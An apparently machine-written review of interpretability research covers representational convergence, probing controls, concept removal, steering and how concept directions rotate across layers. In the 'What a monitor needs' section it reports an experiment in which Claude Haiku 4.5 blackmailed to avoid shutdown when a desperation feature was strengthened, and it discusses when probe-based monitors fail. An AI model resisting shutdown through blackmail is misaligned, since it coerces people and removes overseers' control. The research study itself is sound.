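Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, training objective or type of input. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In their analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and the networks come to represent the world that produces them.

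The first comparison covered 78 vision models and 1,000 photographs. It measured the similarity of two models by how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours they shared. Models that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks were more similar to one another than weaker models were. However, more than half of the models were small ResNets, each trained on a different collection of real or synthetic images, and these differences in training data could also have made the weaker models less alike.

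More surprisingly, Huh and colleagues found that better language models matched vision models more closely, even though most of the vision models had learned without any text. They passed 1,024 Wikipedia images through the vision models and the captions through the language models, then checked whether each image had the same neighbours as its caption. More detailed captions also increased the match, as one would expect if both kinds of model were representing the same scene.

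Still, the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, while random neighbours would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions how much of the reported trend remains after calibration. CKA gave only a weak trend, even among models of the same type. Huh and colleagues argue that CKA is too strict because it also compares distances between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is a fair reason to prefer neighbours, but using them narrows the claim to local geometry.

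The paper gives three reasons for convergence. First, each additional task or piece of data rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that has to perform many tasks. Second, a larger network is more likely to find the best of those that remain. Third, training favours simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to be stronger in larger networks.

They also prove convergence in an idealised case. A contrastive learner is trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough capacity and data, it gives observations a and b vectors whose dot product is

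f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together and c is a constant. If waves occur near sand eight times as often as chance predicts, the dot product is log 8 + c. This is true for a network that learns from pictures as well as one that learns from words, provided that every event has exactly one picture and one description. Both networks then have the same geometry.

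Real pictures and descriptions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they suggest that the information two inputs share limits how similar their representations can be. The proof also concerns a learner's final representation, so it gives no reason to expect the similarity in the middle layers. The measurements don't show whether the similarity is there either, because Huh and colleagues compared all pairs of layers and kept the highest score.

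The claim that networks converge on a model of reality is also stronger than the claim that they converge with each other. Networks could become similar because many learn from overlapping data, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often aim for humanlike systems and favour architectures that suit the available hardware. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings of different kinds of input share a structure, but objects that representations cannot converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that matching patterns of similarity do not determine what a representation is about. For example, if an activation occurs for horses and also for cows seen at dusk, correlations alone cannot settle whether it stands for "horse" or for "horse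 or cow at dusk". Even if both objections are correct, the similarity measurements remain valid and can still be used to compare networks.

If networks converge because they model the same world, human brains might resemble them too. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans and concluded that they support both the convergence hypothesis and the view that middle layers match brain activity best. The results on model size are mixed. Several studies found that larger models predicted brain activity better, but in one, this benefit shrank or reversed when the researchers controlled for the length of the models' activations. In another, models trained on 100 million words predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

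### Which concepts two networks share

A single similarity score doesn't show which concepts account for it, so Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compared vision models one concept at a time. For each class of object, they cut images into patches and approximated one network's table of activations A as a product, A ≈ UW. Each of the ten rows of W is a direction representing one concept, and U holds the strength of each concept in each patch. They then trained a linear map to predict these strengths from a second network's activations. A concept's similarity score is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths.

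A test of the method used photographs of birds with pink squares added. One network learned from images in which the square usually marked one species of duck, and another from images in which it appeared at random. The second network's activations could not predict the first network's pink-square concept (the score was near 0), while other concepts still matched.

In four pairs of ordinary models, most concepts scored above 0.6, but some that mattered to one model's decisions had no good match in the other. For example, a ResNet had a concept for hands lifting a barbell, and the best prediction of it from a vision transformer responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people. These comparisons used the second-to-last layers, so they are evidence that the models largely share content near the output. Because the method relies on a trained linear map, it does not test whether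 the geometry matches.

Training also affects which concepts a network has. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) compared four vision transformers with the same architecture, treating concepts as clusters of any shape instead of directions. The more human supervision a model had received, the less its activations were organised by meaning. This fits poorly with the idea that competent networks all approach one arrangement, though the study compared only four models, and one had also been trained on different data.

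Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why similarity might be local. They model the activation for an input x as

f(x) = A(Z(x) ⊙ M(x)) + η(x).

Z(x) is a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes x has, M(x) gives the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the attributes' directions, and η(x) is noise. Only Z(x) is the same in every network. If the directions are almost at right angles to each other and the noise is small, the dot product between the representations of two inputs is roughly the product of their strengths for each attribute they share, summed over those attributes.

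Inputs with many attributes in common are therefore close together in every good network, but longer distances can differ between networks. In the six-item example, horses and bicycles are both things people ride. Network B could place them side by side just by giving this attribute more weight.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rebuild each activation from a few active features. These features often matched better between image and text models than the original activations did. This supports the claim that the models share a set of attributes encoded as directions. They also found that common words matched better than rare ones across language and text-embedding models. They attribute this to noise from limited training data, but it could also be because tokenizers split rare words into more pieces.

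The strength of the hypothesis depends on which differences between networks it allows. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes it as convergence "up to some transform", and methods differ in the transforms they allow. A claim that holds only after a separate sparse autoencoder has processed each network's activations is weaker than a claim about the activations themselves.

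### Similar steps or only similar results

Mahaut and Baroni tested the order of processing in four large vision models: ConvNeXt, which is a convolutional network, and three transformers. ConvNeXt and a standard vision transformer had learned to classify images, DINOv2 had learned without labels, and iGPT had learned to predict the next pixel. For each of 10,000 images, they found its nearest neighbour in one layer and that neighbour's closeness rank in another. Their score is twice the average rank divided by the number of images. It is about 0 if the nearest neighbours stay the same and about 1 if they are unrelated. Unlike CKA, the score can differ depending on which layer the nearest neighbours are taken from, which shows whether one layer holds information that the other lacks.

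In most pairs of models, layers at similar relative depths predicted each other best. Early layers in all four models grouped images by colour, texture and edges. More than 48% of an image's neighbours in these layers shared one of these simple properties with it, compared with about 15% by chance. Later layers of every model except iGPT grouped images more by what the images showed. These results are good evidence for a partly shared order, and they fit the view that concepts build up from simple to abstract.

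The models still reached similar late-layer content in different ways. The two classifiers lost much of their colour and texture information in their late layers, while DINOv2 kept it alongside the more abstract content. In ConvNeXt, concepts did not become steadily easier to read with depth. A probe for pizza was perfect at an early layer, fell to 50% for several layers and then jumped up and down. Similar content in two late layers therefore does not guarantee that the layers before them match.

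iGPT is the best case for a shared middle, because its middle layers grouped images most by meaning and also predicted the other models best. Its late layers lost much of this grouping, which fits the result for AIM, another model that predicts the next piece of an image. In the other three models, images continued to form more meaningful groups up to the late layers. For one photograph of a dog, the late layers of these three models even agreed on two of the three closest neighbours. The shared part of an image network may therefore be wherever its most abstract content is, which need not be the middle.

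## Does a readable concept mean that the network uses it?

The view that concepts build up with depth relies heavily on probe accuracy rising across layers. If a probe for sentiment does much better at layer 8 than at layer 4, the network may have formed the concept in between, but there are three other possible explanations. The probe may have learned the task from its own training examples, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the layer. The label may be easy to guess from the words in the text. Or the concept may be readable even though nothing later in the network uses it. Researchers use control experiments to check for memorisation and word cues, and interventions to check whether the network uses what the probe reads.

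### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training each probe on a second, meaningless task. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is

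selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table shows their results for ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, in percent.

| Activations from | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Layer 1 | MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Layer 1 | MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
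| Layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large MLP is as accurate as the linear probe, but it can learn almost any set of tags, so its accuracy is poor evidence of what ELMo represents. Probes are slightly more accurate on layer 1 but clearly more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in layer 1, which helps a probe guess their tags. We therefore can't tell from a small difference in accuracy which layer represents grammar better.

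Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they give a single tag to a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy is then pure memorisation, which makes the control quite unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that a representation may already contain information that fits the random labels, so a high control score is not always due to the probe. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes or layers on the same control than as an absolute measure.

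A control probe should also be able to use any shortcut available to the real probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

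### A concept that is readable before the first layer

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained linear probes for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. A language model wrote pairs of short texts with the same sentence structure, and only one text in each pair expressed the concept. In one pair, one speaker aims to reach a million followers and the other needs the followers to see something.

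For Llama 3 8B, a probe on the average of the stored embeddings of all the tokens in a text, before any layer had processed them, detected ambition with 87% accuracy. A probe on the last token alone was close to guessing before the first layer, as one would expect, but reached 81% after it, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32.

The words in these short texts already carried most of the information about ambition, and the first layer may have done little more than copy it to the last position. The last-token results alone would make ambition seem to emerge in that layer, but only the last five percentage points or so need an explanation beyond vocabulary. Any claim that a concept emerges at some depth therefore needs a comparison with a probe that sees only the words. Such a comparison already showed that vocabulary accounts for much of the early readability of Bloom's task types.

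As a control, Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on randomly assigned labels and tested them on the real ones, and accuracy fell to about 50%. This control does little to rule out memorisation, because any probe would fail that test. Hewitt and Liang instead trained and tested probes on the same random rule, which measures how much a probe can memorise.

A second experiment used 50 stories of 32 sentences, in which only two sentences expressed ambition. The last-token probe's score at layer 13 rose above its threshold during those sentences and fell afterwards, while a probe on the running average of all tokens did not show this pattern. Abdelwahab and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does more than collect words. However, the running average fails mainly because it includes the earlier sentences. An average over the current sentence alone would be a fairer comparison.

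A better test changes the concept while keeping the words the same. "She wants to run the company" expresses ambition and "She wants the company to run" does not, but both have the same words, so their average embedding is the same. A probe on that average can't tell them apart. If a probe on some layer can, that layer must hold more than vocabulary. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, uses the term "strong decodability" for cases where a probe still works, without retraining, after researchers change what the concept depends on. In "weak decodability", the probe works only on inputs like those it was trained on.

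### Removing the concept

Even strong decodability doesn't show that the network uses a concept. Amnesic probing tests this by removing the concept from the activations and measuring how much worse the network performs. If a probe has found the direction w, then

h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

is the same activation without any component along w. One removal is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the concept along another direction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeated the procedure until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always giving the most common label. They then checked how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

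The table shows their results, in percent, for removals just before BERT's output step. The words were visible to the model, and its accuracy was 94% before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 738 | 76 | 11 | 7 | 12 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 90 | 13 | 12 | 56 |
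| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92 | 32 | 62 | 90 |
| Type of name | 133 | 94 | 86 | 83 | 93 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85 | 59 | 94 | 94 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83 | 59 | 94 | 94 |

Phrase boundaries are easy to read from the activations, but removing them did not reduce accuracy. Removing the broad part of speech reduced accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions reduced it by 4, so the output step seems to depend on part of speech. The first row is weak evidence about use, because BERT's activations have only 768 numbers and removing almost any 738 directions would ruin them.

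Phrase boundaries might still matter earlier in the network. Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict and removed the concepts from one layer at a time. Removing phrase boundaries harmed its predictions most in layers 5 to 7 of 12. A network can therefore use a concept at one layer even if it doesn't use it at another.

These layer-by-layer results also complicate the pipeline that Tenney and colleagues found in BERT, where parts of speech came first. When the words were visible, probes could read the broad part of speech at every layer with more than 80% accuracy. But removing that information had the largest effect at layer 11, where word accuracy fell by 41 points more than it did with random removal. When the word was hidden, removal mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read the part of speech accurately only towards the last layers.

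Amnesic probing can miss a concept that the network uses, because it removes only what a linear classifier can detect, and later layers may rebuild the concept from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues left the input words unmasked and removed the part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than without the removal.

The opposite error can also occur, in which the network fails after a removal even though it never used the concept. The removal may have deleted correlated information too, or produced activations unlike any that later layers received in training. To check for lost correlated information, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct label back and retrained its output step. Word accuracy returned to 97% for the broad part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical links, so removing the links must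 have destroyed other information as well.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that, with the original removal method, the random-removal control did more damage than removing the concept in two of three cases. Mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise, did not have this problem, so their results are better evidence that the network uses a concept.

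### Adding the concept

Steering adds a direction w to the activation instead of removing it, giving h′ = h + αw, where α sets the strength. Researchers then look for the concept in the output. Random directions are again the natural comparison. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models towards answering "I don't know" on questions where their wrong answers varied from sample to sample. The share of "I don't know" answers rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 1 to 9 points for a random direction that disturbed neutral text equally. This is good evidence that the direction can affect the output, but it doesn't show that the network relies on this direction when nobody intervenes.

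A failed steering attempt is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering at one layer changed the probe readings there, but the change disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering across a range of layers did affect the output. The paper attributes the difference to self-repair, in which later layers undo a disturbance. A test at a single layer could therefore miss a direction that affects the model's behaviour.

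The text can also prevent steering from working. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested 50 concepts in four models. They measured a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it. Let r be a list with a 1 for each of those tokens and a 0 for every other token, and let Jv be the change in the output scores when the activation moves by v. For a small push, the change in the concept's probability is approximately

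σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv),

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the output at all. The second, responsiveness, is small when the concept's words are either very unlikely or almost certain. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favours those words over others. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept.

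As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already in the model's top 2.5%. Stronger steering could promote less likely tokens in some models, but it made the text less fluent. Steering this strong probably moves the activations outside their normal range, so its effect is weak evidence of how the network usually works.

The best direction for steering can also differ from the best one for reading, even at the same layer. Suppose an activation is (1 + n, n) when a text has the concept and (n, n) when it doesn't, where n varies for unrelated reasons. The best probe is w = (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels n. But the average difference between the two kinds of text is (1, 0). Steering with the probe's direction would also change the second number, which has nothing to do with the concept.

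Sadeghi and Becker compared directions between these two extremes, adjusting their strength so that all had the same side effect on neutral text. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on truthfulness and sentiment, while the average difference scored only 0.60 to 0.89. But for truthfulness, steering with the best probe shifted the models towards true answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the average difference. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well. So when a good probe steers badly, that is only weak evidence that the network ignores the concept.

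### Why the best layer for reading may not be the best for acting

A direction affects the output only through the later parts of the network that respond to it. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's May *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) decomposed a model's activations into features with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, two features at similar depths in the middle layers became active. Both responded to green in text and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

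The two features promoted or suppressed different later features. The one that changed the answer connected to features for naming colours. The other connected to features for the codes that represent colours in software, and suppressing it did change the model's answer when the question was about the code for green.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether such connections predict which features steer behaviour. They collected 10 groups of three to five similar features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. On a scale where 0 means the right feature always came first and guessing gives 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when it saw the texts that most activated each feature. Adding the downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, while adding the tokens each feature promotes improved it only to 0.446. The connections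 helped, but the score was still far from 0 and the test covered only 10 groups, so they are only a modest guide.

The same reasoning could explain differences between layers. At an early layer, a probe may be able to read a concept from the words even though later layers don't respond to the direction the probe found. The concept may be most readable at the last layer, but there are no later layers to respond to it.

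*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, a trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect on the answers. Steering prompts about London towards Paris did nothing at layer 13, but at layer 22 it made the model place Big Ben in Paris. Steering began to work at about the depth where the answer became readable with the logit lens. Across 24 concepts, the best logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted how strong the effect of steering was, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

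This relationship is partly a result of the test itself, which measures the probability of one next token and so favours directions that the output step can already translate. Other interventions can work at earlier layers. For example, in a test on refusals, Billa found that steering at the middle layer was effective.

Shafran and Geva offer a more general reason why early layers are easier to read than to steer. They estimated that, for a given text, the output is sensitive to only about 8 to 13 directions in early layers and 37 to 97 in deep ones. A probe can use thousands of dimensions, most of which have almost no effect on the output. Restricting probes to the sensitive directions improved steering by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while typical detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

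*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared the best layers for reading emotion with the best layers for steering it in three models that accept text, sound and images. The paper numbers layers from zero.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
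| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In Qwen, adding a joy direction at layer 27, the last layer, raised the probability of joy that a separate classifier assigned to the model's text by 0.02. A random direction had the same effect. Adding the joy direction at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times as much. Wang and colleagues emphasise a 26-fold difference, but they got that figure by comparing steering at four layers with steering at one.

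They conclude that the best layers for steering lie at a relative depth of about 0.5 to 0.75 in every architecture. This claim rests on only three models, and the best layer for one of them, MiniCPM, is uncertain because steering it towards joy at four layers had no clear effect. Reading and steering were still related, with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.55 across the layers of each model.

The best layer for intervening can also be early. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe could perfectly distinguish vision from language at all 32 layers of Chameleon 7B, but changing the activations along the corresponding direction had by far its clearest effect at layer 5.

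During training, a concept can also remain just as readable while the model's predictions become less sensitive to it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) followed 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of name, through the training of two Pythia models. At each stage, it measured how much of the loss's sensitivity to changes in the activations lay along each concept's directions, after subtracting the result for a control task. For several concepts, this sensitivity peaked early and then fell, while probe selectivity, which measures readability, kept rising and then levelled off.

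### What a monitor needs

Defenders of probing can reply that a monitor only has to detect a concept. A probe reading that reliably accompanies deception, for example, is useful even if the network does not use the direction being read. Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that probes are also practical. A linear probe for Llama 3 8B needs only about 4,096 weights, so many probes could run at once. Asking another language model to check the text would take much more compute, and could miss concepts that the monitored model represents but does not write down.

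Sadeghi and Becker show that a probe can be useful as a detector. They steered towards "I don't know" only when a probe predicted that the model could not reach a correct answer. In Llama, this reduced the share of correct answers lost from 7% to 2%, while keeping 65% of the extra "I don't know" responses on uncertain errors. They also tried using the uncertainty of the first answer token instead of the probe. This measure met their preset standard only in Llama and the probe met it only in Qwen, so neither was better across all three models. This is a reason to compare any monitor with simple measures of the output.

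The reply is sound as long as the probe's reading stays correlated with the behaviour. If the network doesn't use the direction, a change in the inputs or further training could break that correlation without affecting the model's performance. Truth probes can invert on new kinds of statements, and a model can contain readable information about whether its answer is correct without using it. A monitor should therefore read the layer where the probe stays accurate on deliberately changed inputs, which may not be the best layer for steering.

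Causal tests can still help researchers decide what to monitor. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation and tested them in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one feature made the model blackmail when they strengthened it. That feature connected downstream to features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. A monitor based on the other features might raise an alarm whenever the model read a story about a desperate person.

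## Does a concept keep the same direction from layer to layer?

A probe trained on one layer works at another only if the concept has a similar direction in both. The logit lens depends on the same condition, because it applies the output layer's directions to every layer. Both tools give a fair picture of how a concept develops with depth when its direction is stable, but if the direction rotates, they can fail to detect a concept that the network still represents.

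### What a rotation does to a probe

Suppose each activation has two numbers. At layer 10, activations for texts that express a concept are centred at (2, 0) and those for other texts at (−2, 0), with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in each number. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 is right 97.7% of the time.

Now suppose the next few layers rotate every activation by 60 degrees. The centres move to (1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73), which are as far apart as before, so a retrained probe with w = (0.5, 0.87) is again right 97.7% of the time. But the old probe uses only the first number, where the centres are now half as far apart.

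| Rotation | Cosine between old and new direction | Accuracy of the old probe | Accuracy of a retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 95.8% | 97.7% |
| 60° | 0.5 | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 90° | 0 | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 120° | −0.5 | 15.9% | 97.7% |

The logit lens would have the same problem. If (1, 0) were the unembedding direction for the token "angry", the average score for "angry" would halve after the 60-degree rotation, even though the model would still represent anger just as clearly.

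How much accuracy the old probe loses depends on the noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, the probe would still be right 97.7% of the time after a 60-degree rotation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out that a linear probe responds only to an activation's component along w. Movement at right angles to w therefore has no effect on the probe. That paper moved probes between related models at the same layer, but the geometry is the same for two layers of one model.

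A probe can also fail at another layer when the direction has not changed, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the concept has rotated. If a layer added (3, 0) to every activation, the centres would be at (5, 0) and (1, 0), and the old probe would label most texts positive.

### Probes moved between layers

The tuned lens needs a separate translator for each layer, but this is only weak evidence that concept directions rotate between layers. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the translator's whole advantage came from its offset, which adds the same vector to every activation and so doesn't rotate them.

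*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives a more direct test. It trained a probe at each layer to predict numerical scores for a model's preferences, then tested each probe on the activations from every other layer. It measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual scores, which stays the same if every prediction shifts by the same amount.

The probes' directions formed two groups, one from layers 2 to 17 and the other from layers 29 to 59. Within the late group, any two directions had a cosine of at least 0.5, and those from adjacent layers had a cosine of at least 0.8. From about layer 26 on, a probe from any layer predicted well at any other layer in that range, so probes transferred even between layers whose directions were up to 60 degrees apart. The early directions were almost at right angles to the late ones, and probes transferred poorly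 between the two groups.

These results suggest that this concept has the same usable direction throughout the later layers but different ones in earlier layers. The cosines alone would be weaker evidence, because the best probe can also rotate between layers when the only change is in the noise that the probe must cancel.

### Features that find no match

Sparse autoencoders let researchers compare thousands of features across layers without choosing a concept first. A researcher trains one autoencoder per layer and, for each feature, looks for the feature at the next layer with the most similar direction. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They counted a match as close if the cosine similarity between the two directions was at least 0.3.

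They also compared the layers' feature directions as a whole. For each layer, they took the 50 dimensions in which the features varied most and measured how well these lined up with those of the next layer. A score of 1 means the two sets span the same subspace, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Step | GPT-2 Small: no close match | GPT-2 Small: alignment | Gemma 2 2B: no close match | Gemma 2 2B: alignment |
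|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 86.8% | 0.26 | 82.8% | 0.23 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 16.0% | 0.95 | 51.9% | 0.36 |
| Later layers | 30–40% | above 0.9 | under 5% | 0.34–0.51 |

Both models have a sharp break after layer 0. Cho and colleagues attribute it to layer 0 representing each token's identity before attention has brought in much context. In later layers, the two measures give different results. Nearly all of Gemma's features have a match, but the subspaces align only moderately. The low threshold may explain this. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so a feature could rotate further than in the 60-degree example and still count as having persisted.

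Features for a single word persisted much better than others. Cho and colleagues counted a feature as single-token if one complete word clearly dominated the 20 tokens that activated it most. In GPT-2 Small, only 364 of about 295,000 features qualified, and 91% of them were in layer 0. Their similarity to features in later layers averaged 10.7 standard deviations above a baseline, compared with 4.0 for mixed features, which respond to several different tokens. Single-token features also aligned more closely with their token's embedding, with an average cosine of 0.67 compared with 0.39. So directions that record which word is present seem to survive the break best.

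A feature in one layer may have no match in the next even when the network has not changed its representation. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns only to rebuild its own layer, so autoencoders trained on different layers can divide the same information differently. One might learn a single feature for pets, and the next might learn separate features for cats and dogs. Cho and colleagues found that different kinds of autoencoder gave features with different causal roles, even on the same base model.

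Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train each layer's features to predict the features of the next layer. In eight models, this gave stronger matches between adjacent layers than other methods did. They acknowledge that the match scores partly measure what the method trains for. Their results show that one can find features that match between adjacent layers, but not how many of the network's own directions stay fixed.

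### One dictionary for several layers

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid the matching step by learning one set of features for several layers at once. Let x₁ to x_L be the activations of L layers for the same token. In the notation of Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, a crosscoder computes

z = S(ReLU(E₁ᵀx₁ + … + E_Lᵀx_L + b)),

x̂_l = D_l z + b_l.

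The matrices E multiply the activations, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and S keeps only the strongest features. The result, z, lists how active each feature is. The matrix D_l uses z to compute x̂_l, a reconstruction of layer l's activation x_l, and training makes each x̂_l as close to x_l as possible. All layers share z, but each has its own D_l, so the same feature can have a different direction at every layer. A crosscoder can therefore track a concept even when its direction rotates between layers.

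Earlier work had found that a feature's vectors have similar lengths across layers, which suggests that features persist. Demou and colleagues tested this with a score called coherence. They added up a feature's dependence on each layer and divided the total by its largest dependence on any one layer. A feature that depends equally on eight layers scores 8. If its dependence is 1 on one layer, 0.5 on two others and 0 on the remaining five, it scores 2.

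For crosscoders trained on eight places in the middle layers of four models, coherence was above 7 when dependence was measured by the length of a feature's vector in D_l. It was only about 2 when dependence was measured by the change in the feature's activation after one layer's input was set to zero. The typical feature therefore helps to rebuild nearly all eight layers, but one or two layers determine whether it is active.

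Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure of the standard crosscoder, because its training doesn't reward a feature for using several layers. Their evidence is that features tied to few layers tended to detect surface patterns such as digits, while those that used more layers tended to detect concepts such as US states. But the score could be low even when a concept persists in the residual stream, because reading it at one layer is then enough to rebuild it at the others.

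Their improved version hides random layers during training and makes the layers' matrices share a set of components. It roughly doubled the second coherence score, raised the F1 scores of probes by 10 to 30 points and reconstructed the activations more accurately. This suggests that many concepts extend over several middle layers, although the training now favours such features. None of these scores measures whether a feature's direction stays the same, because a vector can keep its length while it rotates.

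### Regions where a concept separates

A series of papers by a single independent researcher measures rotation directly. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, examined seven concepts, including negation and credibility, in 35 models. For each concept, Henry compared texts that express it with matched texts that do not. The separation at layer l is

S(l) = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)),

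where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for the two kinds of text, and tr Σ₊ and tr Σ₋ are the total variances around those averages.

This curve often has several peaks. In Pythia 1.4B, the concept of temporal order had peaks at relative depths of about 0.17 and 0.50. Henry divides the network at the low points between peaks and calls the resulting sections concept allocation zones. On average, each concept had 2.2 zones per model. In a later study of 28 models and 17 concepts, *Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026), 76% of concept-model pairs had more than one zone. The count depends on how large a bump must be to qualify as a peak. In GPT-2 XL, lowering the threshold from 10% to 0.5% of the maximum raised the total for seven concepts from 7 to 10.

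When a concept had both a shallow and a deep peak, its directions at the two peaks differed greatly, with an average cosine between 0.12 and 0.41 depending on the concept (angles of about 66 to 83 degrees). Henry predicted that the shallow direction would be closer to the embeddings of words associated with the concept, but found cosines of only about 0.02 at both peaks. It is unclear whether the model has two separate representations or one that rotates gradually.

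Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, follows the direction from μ₋ to μ₊ through each region, for 17 concepts in 29 models. The cosine between the directions at a region's first and last layers was 0.285 on average, or about 73 degrees. In 91.5% of the concept-model combinations, the cosine was below 0.5, meaning the direction rotated by more than 60 degrees. Every model's average was also below 0.5, ranging from 0.10 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.49 in Qwen 2.5 3B.

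Noise can make a stable direction look as if it rotates, so Henry estimated the same direction from two halves of the data. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.97 in seven models. But this check used the layer with the strongest separation, and estimates at a region's first layer are usually noisier. If the first-layer estimate had a cosine of only 0.5 with the true direction and the last-layer estimate had 0.98, a concept that never rotated would have a measured cosine of about 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, assuming independent errors. Noise could thus account for a substantial part of the apparent rotation, but probably not all of it. Wider regions also showed more rotation, so the average depends on where the method sets the region boundaries.

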